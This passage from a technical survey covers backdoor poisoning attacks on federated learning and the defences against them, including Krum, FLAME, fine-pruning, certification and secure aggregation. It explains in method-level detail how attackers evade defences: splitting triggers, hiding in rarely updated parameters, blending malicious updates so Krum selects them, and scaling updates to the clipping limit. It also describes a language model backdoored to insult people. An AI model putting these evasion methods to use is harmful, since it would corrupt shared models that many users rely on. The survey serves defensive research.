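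Nguyen and colleagues support the noise step with a theorem based on differential privacy, a guarantee that changing one record barely affects the probabilities of a program's outputs. A parameter ε measures how much they may change, and another, δ, is the small probability that the guarantee fails. The theorem requires

λ = √(2 · ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

Meaningful privacy would require values such as ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, which make λ about 4.8. The noise in each parameter would then be nearly five times the length of an entire median update. A model with half a million parameters could not learn under that much noise, so the experiments must have used a far larger ε, for which the guarantee is very weak. The proof also covers only linear models, so Nguyen and colleagues rely on experiments for neural networks.

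### Other ways to tell updates apart

Most of these defences reduce the difference between two updates to one number, an angle or a distance. *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning* (2023) combines cosine distance, straight-line (Euclidean) distance, and Manhattan distance, which adds up the sizes of the changes in all the parameters. Suppose one update shifts a single parameter by 1, and another shifts 10,000 parameters by 0.01 each. Both have moved a straight-line distance of 1, but their Manhattan distances are 1 and 100.

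In one test on CIFAR-10, the attacker used an edge-case backdoor and kept the update close to the global model. Any single measure left the attack success rate between 54% and 67%, while all three together reduced it to 3.1%. The method also lowered the success rate from 61% to zero on loan records and from 89% to 6% on tweets, losing less than one point of clean accuracy. On CINIC-10, a larger set of photographs, the rate fell from 36% to 5%, but clean accuracy dropped by nearly four points. The method assumes that a backdoored update will be unusual by at least one of the three measures.

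DeepSight examines how each client's model behaves. *Venomancer* (2024) proposes a backdoor attack, tests it against defences including DeepSight, and describes how DeepSight works. The server feeds random inputs to the models, 20,000 for each of three random seeds, and records the activations of the output layer. It then uses statistical and machine-learning methods to separate suspicious models from normal ones. The server doesn't need to collect data for this test, but the approach relies on a backdoor leaving signs even when the trigger is absent.

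Two methods look for finer evidence. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (2025) introduces AlignIns, which examines the direction of each update at several levels of detail and filters out suspicious ones. Checking only the overall direction can miss an attack. If an attacker reverses 1% of an update's parameters and all the parameters are of equal size, the cosine similarity to the original is still 0.98. AlignIns outperformed earlier defences in the paper's own tests, and the paper also analyses its robustness. *MARS* (Wan, Ning and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "malignity-aware" defence, which is meant to respond to signs of the backdoor itself instead of to unusual updates in general.

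### Removing a backdoor after training

A developer who suspects a backdoor can also try to remove it from the finished model. This requires clean data or cooperative clients, but not access to individual updates or knowledge of which clients were malicious.

The simplest method is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little longer on clean examples. This can fail because a neuron that outputs zero on every clean example receives no gradient from those examples, so fine-tuning does not change it. A backdoor that depends on such neurons survives.

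*Fine-Pruning* (2018), by Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, adds fine-tuning to pruning. The developer first removes neurons that clean inputs leave inactive, then fine-tunes the remaining network to restore any lost accuracy. An attacker who expects pruning can place the backdoor in neurons that clean inputs also use, but fine-tuning can then alter those neurons.

Liu and his co-authors tested fine-pruning on three backdoors, using attackers who had anticipated pruning and attackers who had not. When the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer, fine-pruning removed the backdoor completely in most cases. It was less effective on a traffic-sign model, where any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker. The attack's success rate fell from 99% to 29%, or from 90% to 37% if the attacker had anticipated pruning. The attacker in these tests controlled the whole of training, which a malicious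 client does not.

In federated learning, the server often has no clean data to use for finding inactive neurons. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) proposes a defence in which the clients help choose which neurons to prune. The server then adjusts extreme weights, and the clients fine-tune the model together. Further training improved accuracy on the main task without restoring the backdoor.

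Ozdayi and colleagues found that the robust learning rate can also clean a model late in training. The server uses plain averaging until the model has nearly converged, then switches to voting on each parameter. This takes less time than voting from the start, and the server can switch whenever it suspects an attack.

Methods that rely on clients still have to allow for malicious ones. An attacker's clients could report false activity to protect the neurons that carry the backdoor, or keep training on poisoned data during fine-tuning.

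## Do these defences hold against attackers who adapt to them?

Most of these defences do not hold against attackers who adapt to them. Researchers usually test a new defence against existing attacks, but an adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. In tests published in 2025 and later extended, one or two such attackers among 20 clients planted backdoors despite Krum, norm clipping, a median-based rule and FLAME. Krum combined with fine-tuning withstood the attacks, but this combination needs clean data on the server and lowers accuracy.

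Earlier attackers had already made progress by changing the trigger or the part of the model that stores the backdoor, without targeting any one defence.

### Splitting the trigger

*DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the distributed backdoor attack, which *FLAME* later used in its tests. Suppose the trigger is a pattern of four short bars near the corner of a picture. Four malicious clients each train on pictures with a different one of the bars. The attacker later activates the backdoor with all four bars, a pattern that no client trained on.

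The idea is that one bar changes a client's model less than the whole trigger does, so each malicious update looks more like an honest one. Under RFA, the version of the geometric median mentioned earlier, the four attackers' updates were closer to the median than a single attacker's. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the single attacker failed for at least 80 rounds while the four succeeded. Under FoolsGold on MNIST, the four attackers had a 92% success rate in round 30, compared with 3% for the single attacker.

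The distributed backdoor also seemed to last longer than the ordinary one. In one test on MNIST, each attacker sent a single scaled-up update and then left. Fifty rounds later, the distributed backdoor still worked on 89% of triggered images, and the ordinary one on 21%.

These tests compared four attackers with one, although they kept the total number of trigger pixels about equal. FoolsGold gave each of the four attackers less weight than the single attacker, and Xie, Huang and colleagues suggested that the attack still worked because the four weights could add up to more than the single attacker's. If so, four clients would have that advantage whatever trigger they used.

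### More pieces or more attackers?

In November 2026, Lian, Zeng and Wang, in *SoK*, separated the two effects. (The title stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a label that many survey papers in security share, including the 2025 benchmark cited earlier.) They reviewed 19 studies of distributed and coordinated backdoors and found none that compared a split trigger with the same number of attackers using the whole trigger. So they ran that comparison themselves, with 100 clients, ten of whom took part in each round. The main experiment included three versions of the attack:

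- One malicious client uses the whole trigger.
- Four malicious clients all use the whole trigger.
- Four malicious clients use one piece each.

Every version used the same data, and the server sampled clients in the same order. The difference between the first two versions therefore measures the effect of adding attackers, and the difference between the last two measures the effect of splitting.

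Across 875 runs, including variants with 14 attackers, adding attackers always raised the attack success rate. The average increase ranged from 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points, depending on the dataset, model and schedule. Splitting the trigger changed the rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when the malicious clients' training could be tuned to the same extent for the split and unsplit versions.

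Lian and colleagues also approximately reproduced the original test of how long a backdoor lasts, this time on CIFAR-10. After 100 rounds of honest training, four attackers with one piece of the trigger each were 8.5 points ahead of a single attacker, in line with the 2020 claim, but four attackers with the whole trigger were 22.8 points ahead. A single attacker who sent four poisoned updates came within 6.1 points of the four with the whole trigger. Most of the original advantage therefore came from sending four poisoned updates instead of one.

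Splitting the trigger can still help if the pieces are far apart. The table shows its effect on CIFAR-10 after 100 honest rounds, compared with the same four attackers using the whole trigger.

| Position of the four pieces | Change in attack success rate from splitting |
|---|---|
| Close together, as in the original attack | −9.6 points |
| Eight pixels apart | +3.8 points |
| In the four corners of the picture | +16.6 points |

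Xie, Huang and colleagues had reported the opposite, that pieces in the corners worked badly. They suggested that an image network could not connect such distant pieces because it examines small neighbourhoods of pixels. It is unclear why the results differ, but the attack schedule may matter. In their experiments, each attacker sent one scaled-up update, while the 2026 attackers sent ordinary updates over 200 rounds.

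The network may not need to connect the pieces. In the 2026 experiments, when models were trained on separate pieces, the most effective single piece had a median of 86% of the whole trigger's success rate, compared with 19% when models were trained on the whole trigger. A split attack therefore tends to plant several small backdoors, and a defence tested only on the whole trigger might leave one of them working. None of 15 papers that used the distributed attack in their experiments had checked this.

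Lian and colleagues tested split and whole backdoors against Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it. The defence suppressed the individual pieces as well as the whole trigger. However, when the pieces were in the corners, the split backdoor still succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 35% for the whole one.

Splitting the trigger did not help the attackers evade aggregation defences. Under Multi-Krum, FLAME and FLTrust on CIFAR-10, split triggers succeeded 3–9% of the time and whole triggers 9–28%. The 2020 tests used different defences, but these results weaken the general claim that split triggers are stealthier. The findings about layout are less certain than the consistent effect of adding attackers, because each configuration had only five random runs and Lian and colleagues added the tests with separated pieces after seeing their main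 results.

### Hiding in parameters that honest clients rarely change

A backdoor usually fades after the attacker leaves because honest clients keep changing the same parameters. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) observed in *Neurotoxin* that a small share of parameters accounts for most of the length of a typical gradient from an honest client. The attacker uses the previous round's global update to estimate which parameters these are and leaves them out of its own update, so the backdoor has to use parameters that honest clients change less.

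This exploits the balance described two sections ago, in which honest training pulls a parameter back only if the honest loss has some curvature in that direction. The attacker looks for parameters with little pull. A small recent change is an imperfect sign of this, because a parameter may have stopped moving after reaching its best value, in which case honest training will pull it back if the attacker moves it. The method improved durability only when the attacker left out a small share of the parameters.

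The main result comes from a word predictor trained on Reddit posts by 8,000 clients, with ten taking part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to complete phrases such as "people in Athens are" with an insult. After the attacker left, an ordinary backdoor's success rate fell below 50% in 11 rounds, while the new one's stayed above 50% for 67. Across ten language and vision tasks, Zhang, Panda and colleagues say their backdoors lasted roughly twice as long as the best earlier ones. They could also use a single word as the trigger, which had not worked before because honest updates almost always overwrote what the model had learned about it.

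The server used norm clipping in all of these experiments, with the tightest limit that did not interfere with training. Clipping limits an update's norm but not which parameters it changes, so it does not counter this strategy directly. Even so, 67 rounds is short compared with the 2,200 that training can last, so an attacker whose backdoor must survive until the model is released would have to attack late or attack again.

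### Designing a trigger that training will not erase

Most earlier attackers either chose a trigger in advance or tuned it to their own copy of the model. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A3FL*, pointed out that this ignores how the global model changes as other clients train it. Their attacker therefore adjusts the trigger during the attack, looking for one that would still work if the global model had been trained specifically to ignore it. Such a trigger should also survive ordinary honest training, which does not target it. *A3FL* aims to correct two weaknesses it identifies in earlier attacks, which had low success when the attacker could act only a few times and faded rapidly once the attacker stopped.

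*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) independently tested the attack on CIFAR-10. Under plain averaging, the attack reached a success rate of 97%, compared with 58% for a fixed trigger. Its success rate was still above 50% at the end of the test, 300 rounds after the attack stopped. The fixed trigger also lasted for 263 rounds, so the attack's clearer advantage in this test was its higher success rate.

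Optimised triggers are hard to defend against partly because the model may need little change to respond to them. Dao and colleagues found that these triggers could succeed on up to 60% of CIFAR-10 test images before any poisoning. The images that succeed at this stage are adversarial examples, and no aggregation rule can prevent them from working because they do not depend on a malicious update.

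### How much depends on the experiment

*BackFed* is a benchmark that runs attacks and defences under the same conditions. In its main CIFAR-10 tests, ten of the 100 clients are malicious, the server samples ten clients at random in each round, and the attack lasts 300 rounds. The malicious clients do not know which defence the server uses. The table shows the average attack success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

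| Defence | Fixed trigger, repeated ordinary updates | Fixed trigger, scaled-up updates in one round | A3FL, repeated ordinary updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 58.2% | 99.4% | 96.9% |
| Median | 59.5% | 49.8% | 98.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 0% | 90.0% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3% | 0% | 64.5% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% | 31.9% |

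The trimmed mean seems almost perfect in the second column and worse than no defence in the first, although the trigger is the same in both. Krum shows the opposite pattern. Dao and colleagues attribute its failure to the scaled-up updates, which score well because they lie close to one another. But on handwritten characters, the same kind of attack succeeded against Krum less than 1% of the time. Averages also hide how the success rate changes during an attack. Against the robust learning rate, the fixed trigger succeeded 11.3% of the time on average over the last 30 rounds, but at its peak it had succeeded every time.

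The strength of the distributed attack depended heavily on how clients took part. The original experiments with repeated attacks included every attacker in every round. With random sampling and an equal number of trigger pixels, the split trigger reached 37.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 58.2% for a fixed one. On handwritten characters, the figures were 0.2% and 65.2%. When Dao and colleagues had all the attackers take part at once, as in the original tests, the distributed attack became stronger and lasted longer.

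The advantage of Neurotoxin, the attack that hides in rarely changed parameters, depended on the malicious clients sharing one poisoned dataset, as they did in the original work. Dao and colleagues gave each malicious client its own poisoned dataset, reasoning that separate devices would hold different data. The clients then chose different parameters to avoid, so together they changed many that honest clients also used, and the backdoor faded faster. Dao and colleagues also noted that the original experiments had used the same dataset to poison the model and to measure the attack.

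A backdoor's measured lifespan also depends partly on the server's learning rate, which is not part of the attack. With a high rate, the model learns the backdoor quickly, but honest updates also erase it quickly once the attacker leaves. A low rate slows both processes.

Some differences come from programming errors. Dao and colleagues found that the official code for A3FL allowed pixel values that no real image could have, and correcting this made the attack considerably weaker. They also found that a mistake in code for another attack, 3DFed, made the DeepSight defence much worse at detecting malicious updates.

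FLAME's results show the combined effect of such choices. Its designers found that it cut the success rate of a strong CIFAR-10 backdoor to 0%. Lian and colleagues measured 28% for a patch trigger from four malicious clients in 100. *BackFed* reported 84% with ten malicious clients, a different patch and a longer attack, and FLAME identified only 11.5% of the malicious updates. None of these attackers designed their updates specifically to defeat FLAME.

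### Attacking a defence whose rules are known

Krum did best overall in the *BackFed* tests with repeated ordinary updates, but those attackers did not know the server was using it. Fenaux and colleagues gave the attacker knowledge of the server's defence. Their attacker looks for the largest step towards the backdoor that the defence will still accept, much as the untargeted attacks of 2019 and 2021 searched for the most harmful acceptable update.

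They divided CIFAR-10 randomly among 20 clients, all of whom took part in every round. The attacker knows the defence and its settings, and sees the honest updates before sending its own. An attack counts as successful if the backdoor works on more than half of the triggered images. The first version of the paper covered Krum, norm clipping and median-of-means, and a later revision added FLAME and Multi-Metrics, which combines three measures of distance.

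| Defence | Malicious clients needed, out of 20 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1 | 97% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 90% |
| Median-of-means | 2 | Over 99% |
| FLAME | 2 | 56% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 99% |

The result for FLAME only just meets the 50% standard. It is still a clear advance for attackers, because an earlier adaptive attack that Fenaux and colleagues cite used nine of 20 clients to defeat FLAME.

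Against Krum, the attacker blends a backdoored update with the average of the honest ones. A larger share of the honest average makes Krum more likely to select the blend but weakens the backdoor. With a roughly equal mix, Krum selected the single malicious client's update in every round. The model's clean accuracy improved, because the blend contained information from all the honest clients, whereas Krum normally adopts one honest client's noisy update. Monitoring accuracy would therefore not have revealed the attack.

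Norm clipping is easier to defeat because the attacker only has to scale its update to the norm limit. With eight malicious clients, the backdoor succeeded at every limit tested. Stricter limits delayed it but reduced clean accuracy by up to 20%.

The median-of-means rule in these tests takes the ordinary median of the group averages for each parameter, whereas the 2017 rule takes their geometric median. Suppose three groups have averages of −0.1, 0 and 0.1 for one parameter, so the median is 0. If a malicious client in the first group sends a huge positive number, that group's average might rise to 100, which would move the median to 0.1. This change is small, but the attacker can make a similar one in every parameter, always in the direction that helps the backdoor. In the tests, the backdoor had a success rate of only 6% with one malicious client but worked almost perfectly with two.

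### Why two defences might succeed where one fails

Fenaux and colleagues explain these failures with a quantity δ, the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one:

δ = ‖E[average honest update] − E[average malicious update]‖,

where E again means the average over the randomness in training. Outlier defences work best when δ is large. As noted earlier, they have to accept malicious updates that lie close enough to the honest ones.

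Methods that remove a backdoor after training have the opposite weakness, because they can fail when δ is large. Fine-tuning on a small clean dataset can correct a model that is already close to a clean one. But a large δ can make the backdoor too strong for limited fine-tuning to remove, and training for much longer on a few examples harms accuracy on everything else.

Suppose an outlier defence stops every attack with δ above a threshold δ₁, and fine-tuning removes every backdoor with δ below δ₂. Together, they leave the attacker only the range between δ₂ and δ₁. If δ₁ is 3 and δ₂ is 2, an attack with δ = 2.5 still defeats both. If better fine-tuning raises δ₂ to 3, no gap remains. The paper's title, *Hammer and Anvil*, refers to this pairing, with fine-tuning as the hammer and the outlier defence as the anvil.

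The hammer adapts super-fine-tuning, which repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate. The high rates are meant to remove the backdoor, and the low rates to restore accuracy. On the federated CIFAR-10 models, the original method destroyed accuracy without removing the backdoor. Fenaux and colleagues therefore clipped the gradients during fine-tuning to limit the size of each step.

The table shows the attack success rate after this clipped fine-tuning on 2,000 clean images, equal to 4% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The trigger was a small patch.

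| Defence during training | 1 malicious client | 2 | 4 | 8 | Clean accuracy with 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 94% | 92% | 99% | 82% |
| Median-of-means | 5% | 85% | 97% | 91% | 82% |
| Norm clipping | 17% | 40% | 68% | 84% | 84% |
| Krum | 12% | 11% | 19% | 36% | 76% |

Fine-tuning alone failed against the patch in every case, and Krum alone had failed against a single attacker, but the combination of the two stayed below 50% throughout. It also stopped a second trigger, which the attacker blended into the whole picture. The combination with norm clipping failed at four malicious clients, and the one with median-of-means failed at two. In the revised paper, three combinations withstood eight malicious clients.

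The combination with Krum also passed when clients' data differed moderately, with clean accuracy between 73% and 74%. On MNIST, it reduced the backdoor's success rate to between 9% and 24%, and clean accuracy stayed above 97%.

The 50% standard is lenient, however. With eight malicious clients on CIFAR-10, the trigger still worked on more than a third of images. Fenaux and colleagues call the loss of accuracy small because they compare it with Krum alone. Krum with fine-tuning reached 70–76% clean accuracy across their main tests, while norm clipping with fine-tuning reached about 84%.

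### Does the combination have to work?

Fenaux and colleagues claim that, with the right settings, a combined defence "must succeed against any attack". Their experiments are encouraging but do not establish this.

The two propositions about δ rest on short verbal arguments that give no values for the thresholds, so only experiments can show whether a gap remains between them. The first threshold also need not exist for every outlier defence. Norm clipping, for example, never rejects an update, and it shortens long updates without changing their direction. The attack on median-of-means works by making malicious updates larger, which should have made them easier to stop. δ also describes only one round, so it does not capture small biases that accumulate across rounds.

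The paper's results on older attacks fit the theory even less well. Fenaux and colleagues class model replacement as an attack with large updates and Neurotoxin as one with small updates, so Krum should stop model replacement and fine-tuning should remove Neurotoxin's backdoor. The table gives the attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger.

| Attack | Krum alone | Clipped fine-tuning alone | Both |
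|---|---|---|---|
| Model replacement | 100% | 6% | 14% |
| Neurotoxin | 4% | 99% | 4% |

Each defence failed against the attack it should have stopped, yet stopped the other one, which it should have missed. The model replacement attack was crude because it also reduced clean accuracy under Krum to 10%, which a server would have noticed. Combining the defences still worked in both cases. But the size of an update evidently does not determine which defence will succeed, so δ cannot be used to guarantee protection against untested attacks.

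The defence also depends on clean data. With only 500 images, Krum and fine-tuning still stopped every backdoor, but accuracy fell to between 57% and 64%. Dao and colleagues excluded clean server data from their benchmark because they consider it incompatible with the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide. That objection applies if the data come from clients. A company could instead collect its own, as FLTrust proposed, provided that the examples resemble what clients have. It would then have to check how much training with clients improves the model. On MNIST, training on the server's 2,400 clean images alone reached 94.7% accuracy, compared with at least 97.4% for the defended federated model.

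Fenaux and colleagues discussed 13 defences but tested their attack on only seven. The first version of their paper did not test MESAS, which examines updates with many different measures, because its code was not public. They conjectured that their attack would defeat MESAS because its design resembles Krum's.

Assuming that the attacker sees every honest update is a strong assumption, but it matters less for some of these results than for others. The attack on Krum uses those updates, while the attacks on norm clipping and median-of-means need only the rule and its settings. An attacker with this much information is a demanding test of the combined defence, but may not be the hardest one. It sends the largest update that the first defence will accept, on the assumption that larger updates are harder to remove. The results for model replacement cast doubt on that assumption.

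An attacker could instead design the backdoor to survive fine-tuning. The Forget-Me-Not attack does this for models trained on one machine. Fenaux and colleagues adapted it to federated learning with eight malicious clients, and clipped fine-tuning reduced its success rate from 95.5% to 35.7%. They did not use an outlier defence during training. A harder test of the combined defences would use an attack designed both to pass Krum and to survive the fine-tuning that follows.

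## Can robustness be certified, and can it coexist with privacy?

Researchers can certify some of a model's predictions against malicious clients, but doing so makes the model less accurate, and the certificates cover either a limited number of attackers or one kind of attack. Robustness can coexist with privacy, though combining them requires much more communication and computation, or lowers accuracy.

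A certificate is a proof that the model's prediction for a particular input would stay the same under any attack within stated limits. For example, a certificate could guarantee that the model would still label a certain picture a stop sign if up to 20 clients were malicious. Convergence theorems don't guarantee predictions for individual inputs, and experiments cover only the attacks they include. A certified prediction can still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs whose predictions are both correct and certified.

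### Training many models and letting them vote

Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, derived a certificate from majority voting:

1. The server picks a random group of k of the n clients and trains a model with that group alone, using any aggregation rule.
2. It repeats this for many groups.
3. All the models vote on each new input, and the label with the most votes wins.

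A malicious client can influence only the models of groups it belongs to. In the worst case, it switches all of their votes from the leading label to the runner-up.

Suppose six clients form all 15 possible pairs, and each pair trains a model. Without an attack, 13 of the models label a picture a stop sign and two label it a speed-limit sign.

| Malicious clients | Models they can influence | Worst-case vote | Still a stop sign? |
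|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 13 to 2 | Yes |
| 1 | 5 | 8 to 7 | Yes |
| 2 | 9 | 4 to 11 | No |

The certificate for this picture therefore covers one malicious client. In general, let q be the share of groups that contain at least one of m malicious clients. The prediction is safe if the leading label's share of the votes exceeds the runner-up's by more than 2q. Even a unanimous vote is safe only if more than half of the groups contain only honest clients.

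On MNIST, with 1,000 clients in groups of ten, there are too many possible groups to train a model on each. Cao and his colleagues instead trained 500 models and used a statistical bound on the vote shares, with at most a 0.1% chance of any false certificate in the whole test set. Certified accuracy was 88% with 20 malicious clients and fell to zero at 61. The fall to zero comes from the formula, not from a successful attack. With 61 malicious clients, about 47% of groups contain at least one, and even 500 unanimous votes cannot prove a large enough lead. They also proved that no certificate can cover more attackers without assumptions about how each group trains its model.

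Smaller groups tolerate more attackers, but each model then learns from less data. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) added a version in which each client belongs to exactly one group, so m malicious clients can change at most m votes. A prediction that wins by 350 votes to 100 therefore holds against at least 124 attackers. With 1,000 clients in 500 groups, certified accuracy on MNIST with 100 malicious clients was 81% when the data were evenly distributed, and at most 74% when clients' data differed more. The CIFAR-10 experiments used only 100 clients in 20 groups, so no certificate could cover more than ten attackers.

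Training 500 small-group models need not be more work for each client than training one shared model, because each client helps train only one of them. However, the server has to store all 500 and run them for every prediction. The vote is also less accurate than a single shared model when nobody attacks.

Voting is likely to work especially badly on rare data. If only ten of 1,000 clients have examples of a rare disease, about 90% of groups of ten contain none of those clients. Models trained without examples of the disease can then outvote those trained with them, so the certificate applies to a wrong answer.

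### Certifying one model with noise

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, certified a single model by adding noise to its parameters:

1. In each round, the server averages the updates, shrinks the model's whole parameter vector to a maximum length ρ, and adds noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter.
2. After training, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model.
3. The copies vote on each input.

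If a backdoor shifts the parameters only slightly compared with the noise, the noisy copies of the clean and backdoored models behave almost alike and elect the same label. The certificate limits the size of the trigger. With R identical attackers, it covers any trigger shorter than

r = σ / (R · L · s) · √( −ln(1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²) / 2 ).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the top two labels, with a margin for sampling error, and L measures how quickly the gradient changes with the data. The number s measures one attacker's influence as the product of its weight in the average, scaling factor, number of training steps, learning rate and the share of its examples that it poisons.

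With the paper's main MNIST settings, one attacker among 20 clients and vote shares of 0.7 and 0.1, r is about 1.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this radius covers turning one black pixel white but not two. A white 5 × 5 square on a black background has a length of 5, so it isn't covered. Doubling the number of attackers or their scaling factor halves r.

The full formula has another factor that strengthens the guarantee when honest training follows the attack, but it makes no measurable difference at these settings. It has an effect only if σ is comparable to ρ, the length limit for the entire model. If σ were half of ρ, the noise in a simple MNIST classifier with 7,850 parameters would be about 44 times as long as the model.

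The theorem also assumes a convex loss and attackers who all act in the same round, by training on poisoned data and scaling up the resulting updates. Xie, Chen and colleagues tested only logistic regression. Their reported radii cover changes to the input but not to the label, because they calculated L for examples whose label stays the same. A backdoor attacker normally changes both. The certificate does not cover a malicious client that sends an arbitrary update, so Cao and colleagues put CRFL's certified accuracy at zero with just one such client.

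Adding more noise certifies robustness against larger triggers but makes the model less accurate. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested the scheme against a later backdoor attack, F3BA. With enough noise to stop the attack in most rounds, the model lost nearly half of its accuracy on its main task.

### Why secure aggregation gets in the way

Most of the defences described so far require the server to examine individual updates, which can reveal a client's private data. Secure aggregation prevents this by showing the server only the sum of the updates. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the masks cancel in the sum.

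| Client | Update | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | 1.0 | +12 − 9 | 4.0 |
| B, honest | 1.2 | −12 − 4 | −14.8 |
| C, malicious | −10 | +9 + 4 | 3.0 |
| Sum | −7.8 | 0 | −7.8 |

The masks cancel, so the server gets the right sum. But the malicious client's message looks ordinary, while honest client B's looks like an outlier. In the real protocol, all messages look random, so the server cannot run Krum, a median, FLTrust or FLAME on them. It can compute only the plain average, which a single client can control.

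Voting avoids part of this conflict because each group needs only plain averaging. However, a sum of ten updates reveals much more about each one than a sum of 1,000 does, and in a group of two, each client can subtract its own update from the sum to find the other's.

### Proving that a hidden update is short

Norm clipping treats each update separately, so it is easier to combine with secure aggregation. The server cannot clip an update it cannot see, but the client can clip it and prove that it has done so. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, designed a protocol for this:

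1. The client clips its update and sends a commitment to each parameter. A commitment hides a number but prevents the client from changing it later.
2. The client adds a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that the update is within the limit and reveals nothing else about it.
3. The server discards clients whose proofs fail and adds up the remaining commitments, which reveals only the sum of their updates.

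Cryptographic arithmetic wraps around at a fixed modulus, as a clock does at 12, so a client could make a long update appear short. With a modulus of 101, for example, an update with values 10 and 1 would appear to have no length, because their squares add up to 101, which counts as zero. The client must therefore also prove that every parameter is small.

For an update with 8,192 parameters, creating a proof took 5.5 seconds and checking it took 0.57 seconds on a cloud machine with 16 virtual processors. The client sent about 1.6 megabytes, compared with about 33 kilobytes for the same update as ordinary 32-bit numbers. The time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so a proof for the largest model tested, with 818,000 parameters, would take about nine minutes per client per round, and longer on a phone.

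These figures are for a limit on each parameter, and limiting the total length adds more overhead. For the per-parameter limit, the server can save time by checking a random sample, which it chooses only after the client has committed to its update. If 1% of the parameters break the limit, a sample of 1,000 misses all of them about once in 23,000 attempts. One huge parameter could defeat a sampled proof of the total length, so Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues compress the update instead.

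The protocol enforces norm clipping, so it has the same weaknesses. Lycklama and colleagues limited updates to 1.5 times the median length and let one malicious client take part in every round, alongside 29 or 39 honest ones. Backdoors on common inputs succeeded less than 10% of the time throughout training, but those on rare inputs reached a 50% success rate after 75 rounds on handwritten digits and after 500 rounds on CIFAR-10.

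### Running a robust rule on hidden updates

A more ambitious approach is to compute the robust rule itself without revealing the updates, using secret sharing. Each client splits every number into random-looking pieces that reveal nothing on their own. To share 1.2 between two servers, for example, the client could send 7.5 to one and −6.3 to the other.

He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2020), in *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning*, used two servers that must not collude. Together they compute the distance between every pair of updates, and one uses these distances to run Krum or a similar rule. The result is identical to the ordinary rule's, and uploading takes clients less than twice as long.

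*ByzSecAgg* (Jahani-Nezhad, Maddah-Ali and Caire, 2023) needs only one server because the clients hold pieces of one another's updates. The server learns the distances between updates and the sum of the updates it selects. Suppose 100 clients train a model with a million parameters, and the system must tolerate ten attackers, ten clients that pool what they know, and ten that drop out. By the paper's formulas, each client sends about 8 million numbers per round, compared with about 100 million in BREA, an earlier system, and one million in ordinary federated learning.

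Both systems reveal the distances between updates. Reconstructing an update exactly would require its distances to roughly as many known updates as the model has parameters, so the distances reveal little about any one update to a large model. But they can reveal which clients have similar data.

Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026), in *GISKARD*, avoided revealing distances and removed the central server. Their system, Giskard, finds the coordinate-wise median by counting:

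1. For each parameter, the participants start with a trial value in the middle of the allowed range.
2. Each participant answers 1 if its own value is at or below the trial value and 0 otherwise. It splits the answer into pieces for a small committee.
3. The committees check that every hidden answer is 0 or 1, then pass the totals up a tree of further committees.
4. The top committee adds a little noise and reveals the total. If most answers are 1, the search continues in the lower half of the range, and otherwise in the upper half.

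In the seven-worker example, the honest values are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Suppose the allowed range is −2 to 2, the noise is negligible and the two attackers always answer 1. At a trial value of 0, only the attackers answer 1, so the search moves up. At a trial value of 1, three honest workers also answer 1, making five of seven, so the search moves down. Further steps converge to the median, 1.0. An attacker can change each count by at most one, however extreme the value it claims to have.

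Touat, Sabater and colleagues evaluated Giskard with up to a million participants. It tolerates attackers as long as they make up less than a quarter of participants. Its busiest participant communicates nearly 1,000 times less than the busiest participant in the closest competing system. The overhead still grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of search steps. Giskard also has the median's weaknesses, including its tendency to ignore rare data.

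### Privacy noise gives attackers cover

Secure aggregation hides the updates, but the trained model can still reveal information about the training data. Differential privacy limits this by adding noise, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. If the guarantee covers whole clients, it also limits how much one malicious client can change the model, which makes it a weak certificate of robustness. This protection weakens quickly as attackers are added. At ε = 1, ten attackers can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

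If clients don't trust the server, each must add the noise to its own update before sending it. For gradients no longer than C and mini-batches of b examples, a standard formula sets the noise in each parameter at

s = 2C / (bε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)),

where δ is again the chance that the guarantee fails. With C = 1, b = 100, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, s is about 0.097. In a model with a million parameters, the noise in one update is then about 97 times as long as the longest permitted gradient. Attackers who shift every parameter by one standard deviation, as in *A Little Is Enough*, can send a bias of the same length and still look honest.

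*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* proves that this noise invalidates the original theory behind Krum, because it stays the same while the true gradient shrinks towards zero. Under a relaxed condition, the theory guarantees only that the squared gradient falls to a level of at least the order of

d · ln(1/δ) / (b · N · ε),

where d is the number of parameters and N the number of training examples. Larger mini-batches help on both counts. Raising b from 100 to 10,000 cuts the noise in the example from 97 times the longest gradient to about once its length. With large batches and a well-chosen rule, the paper's models reached reasonable accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST under attack.

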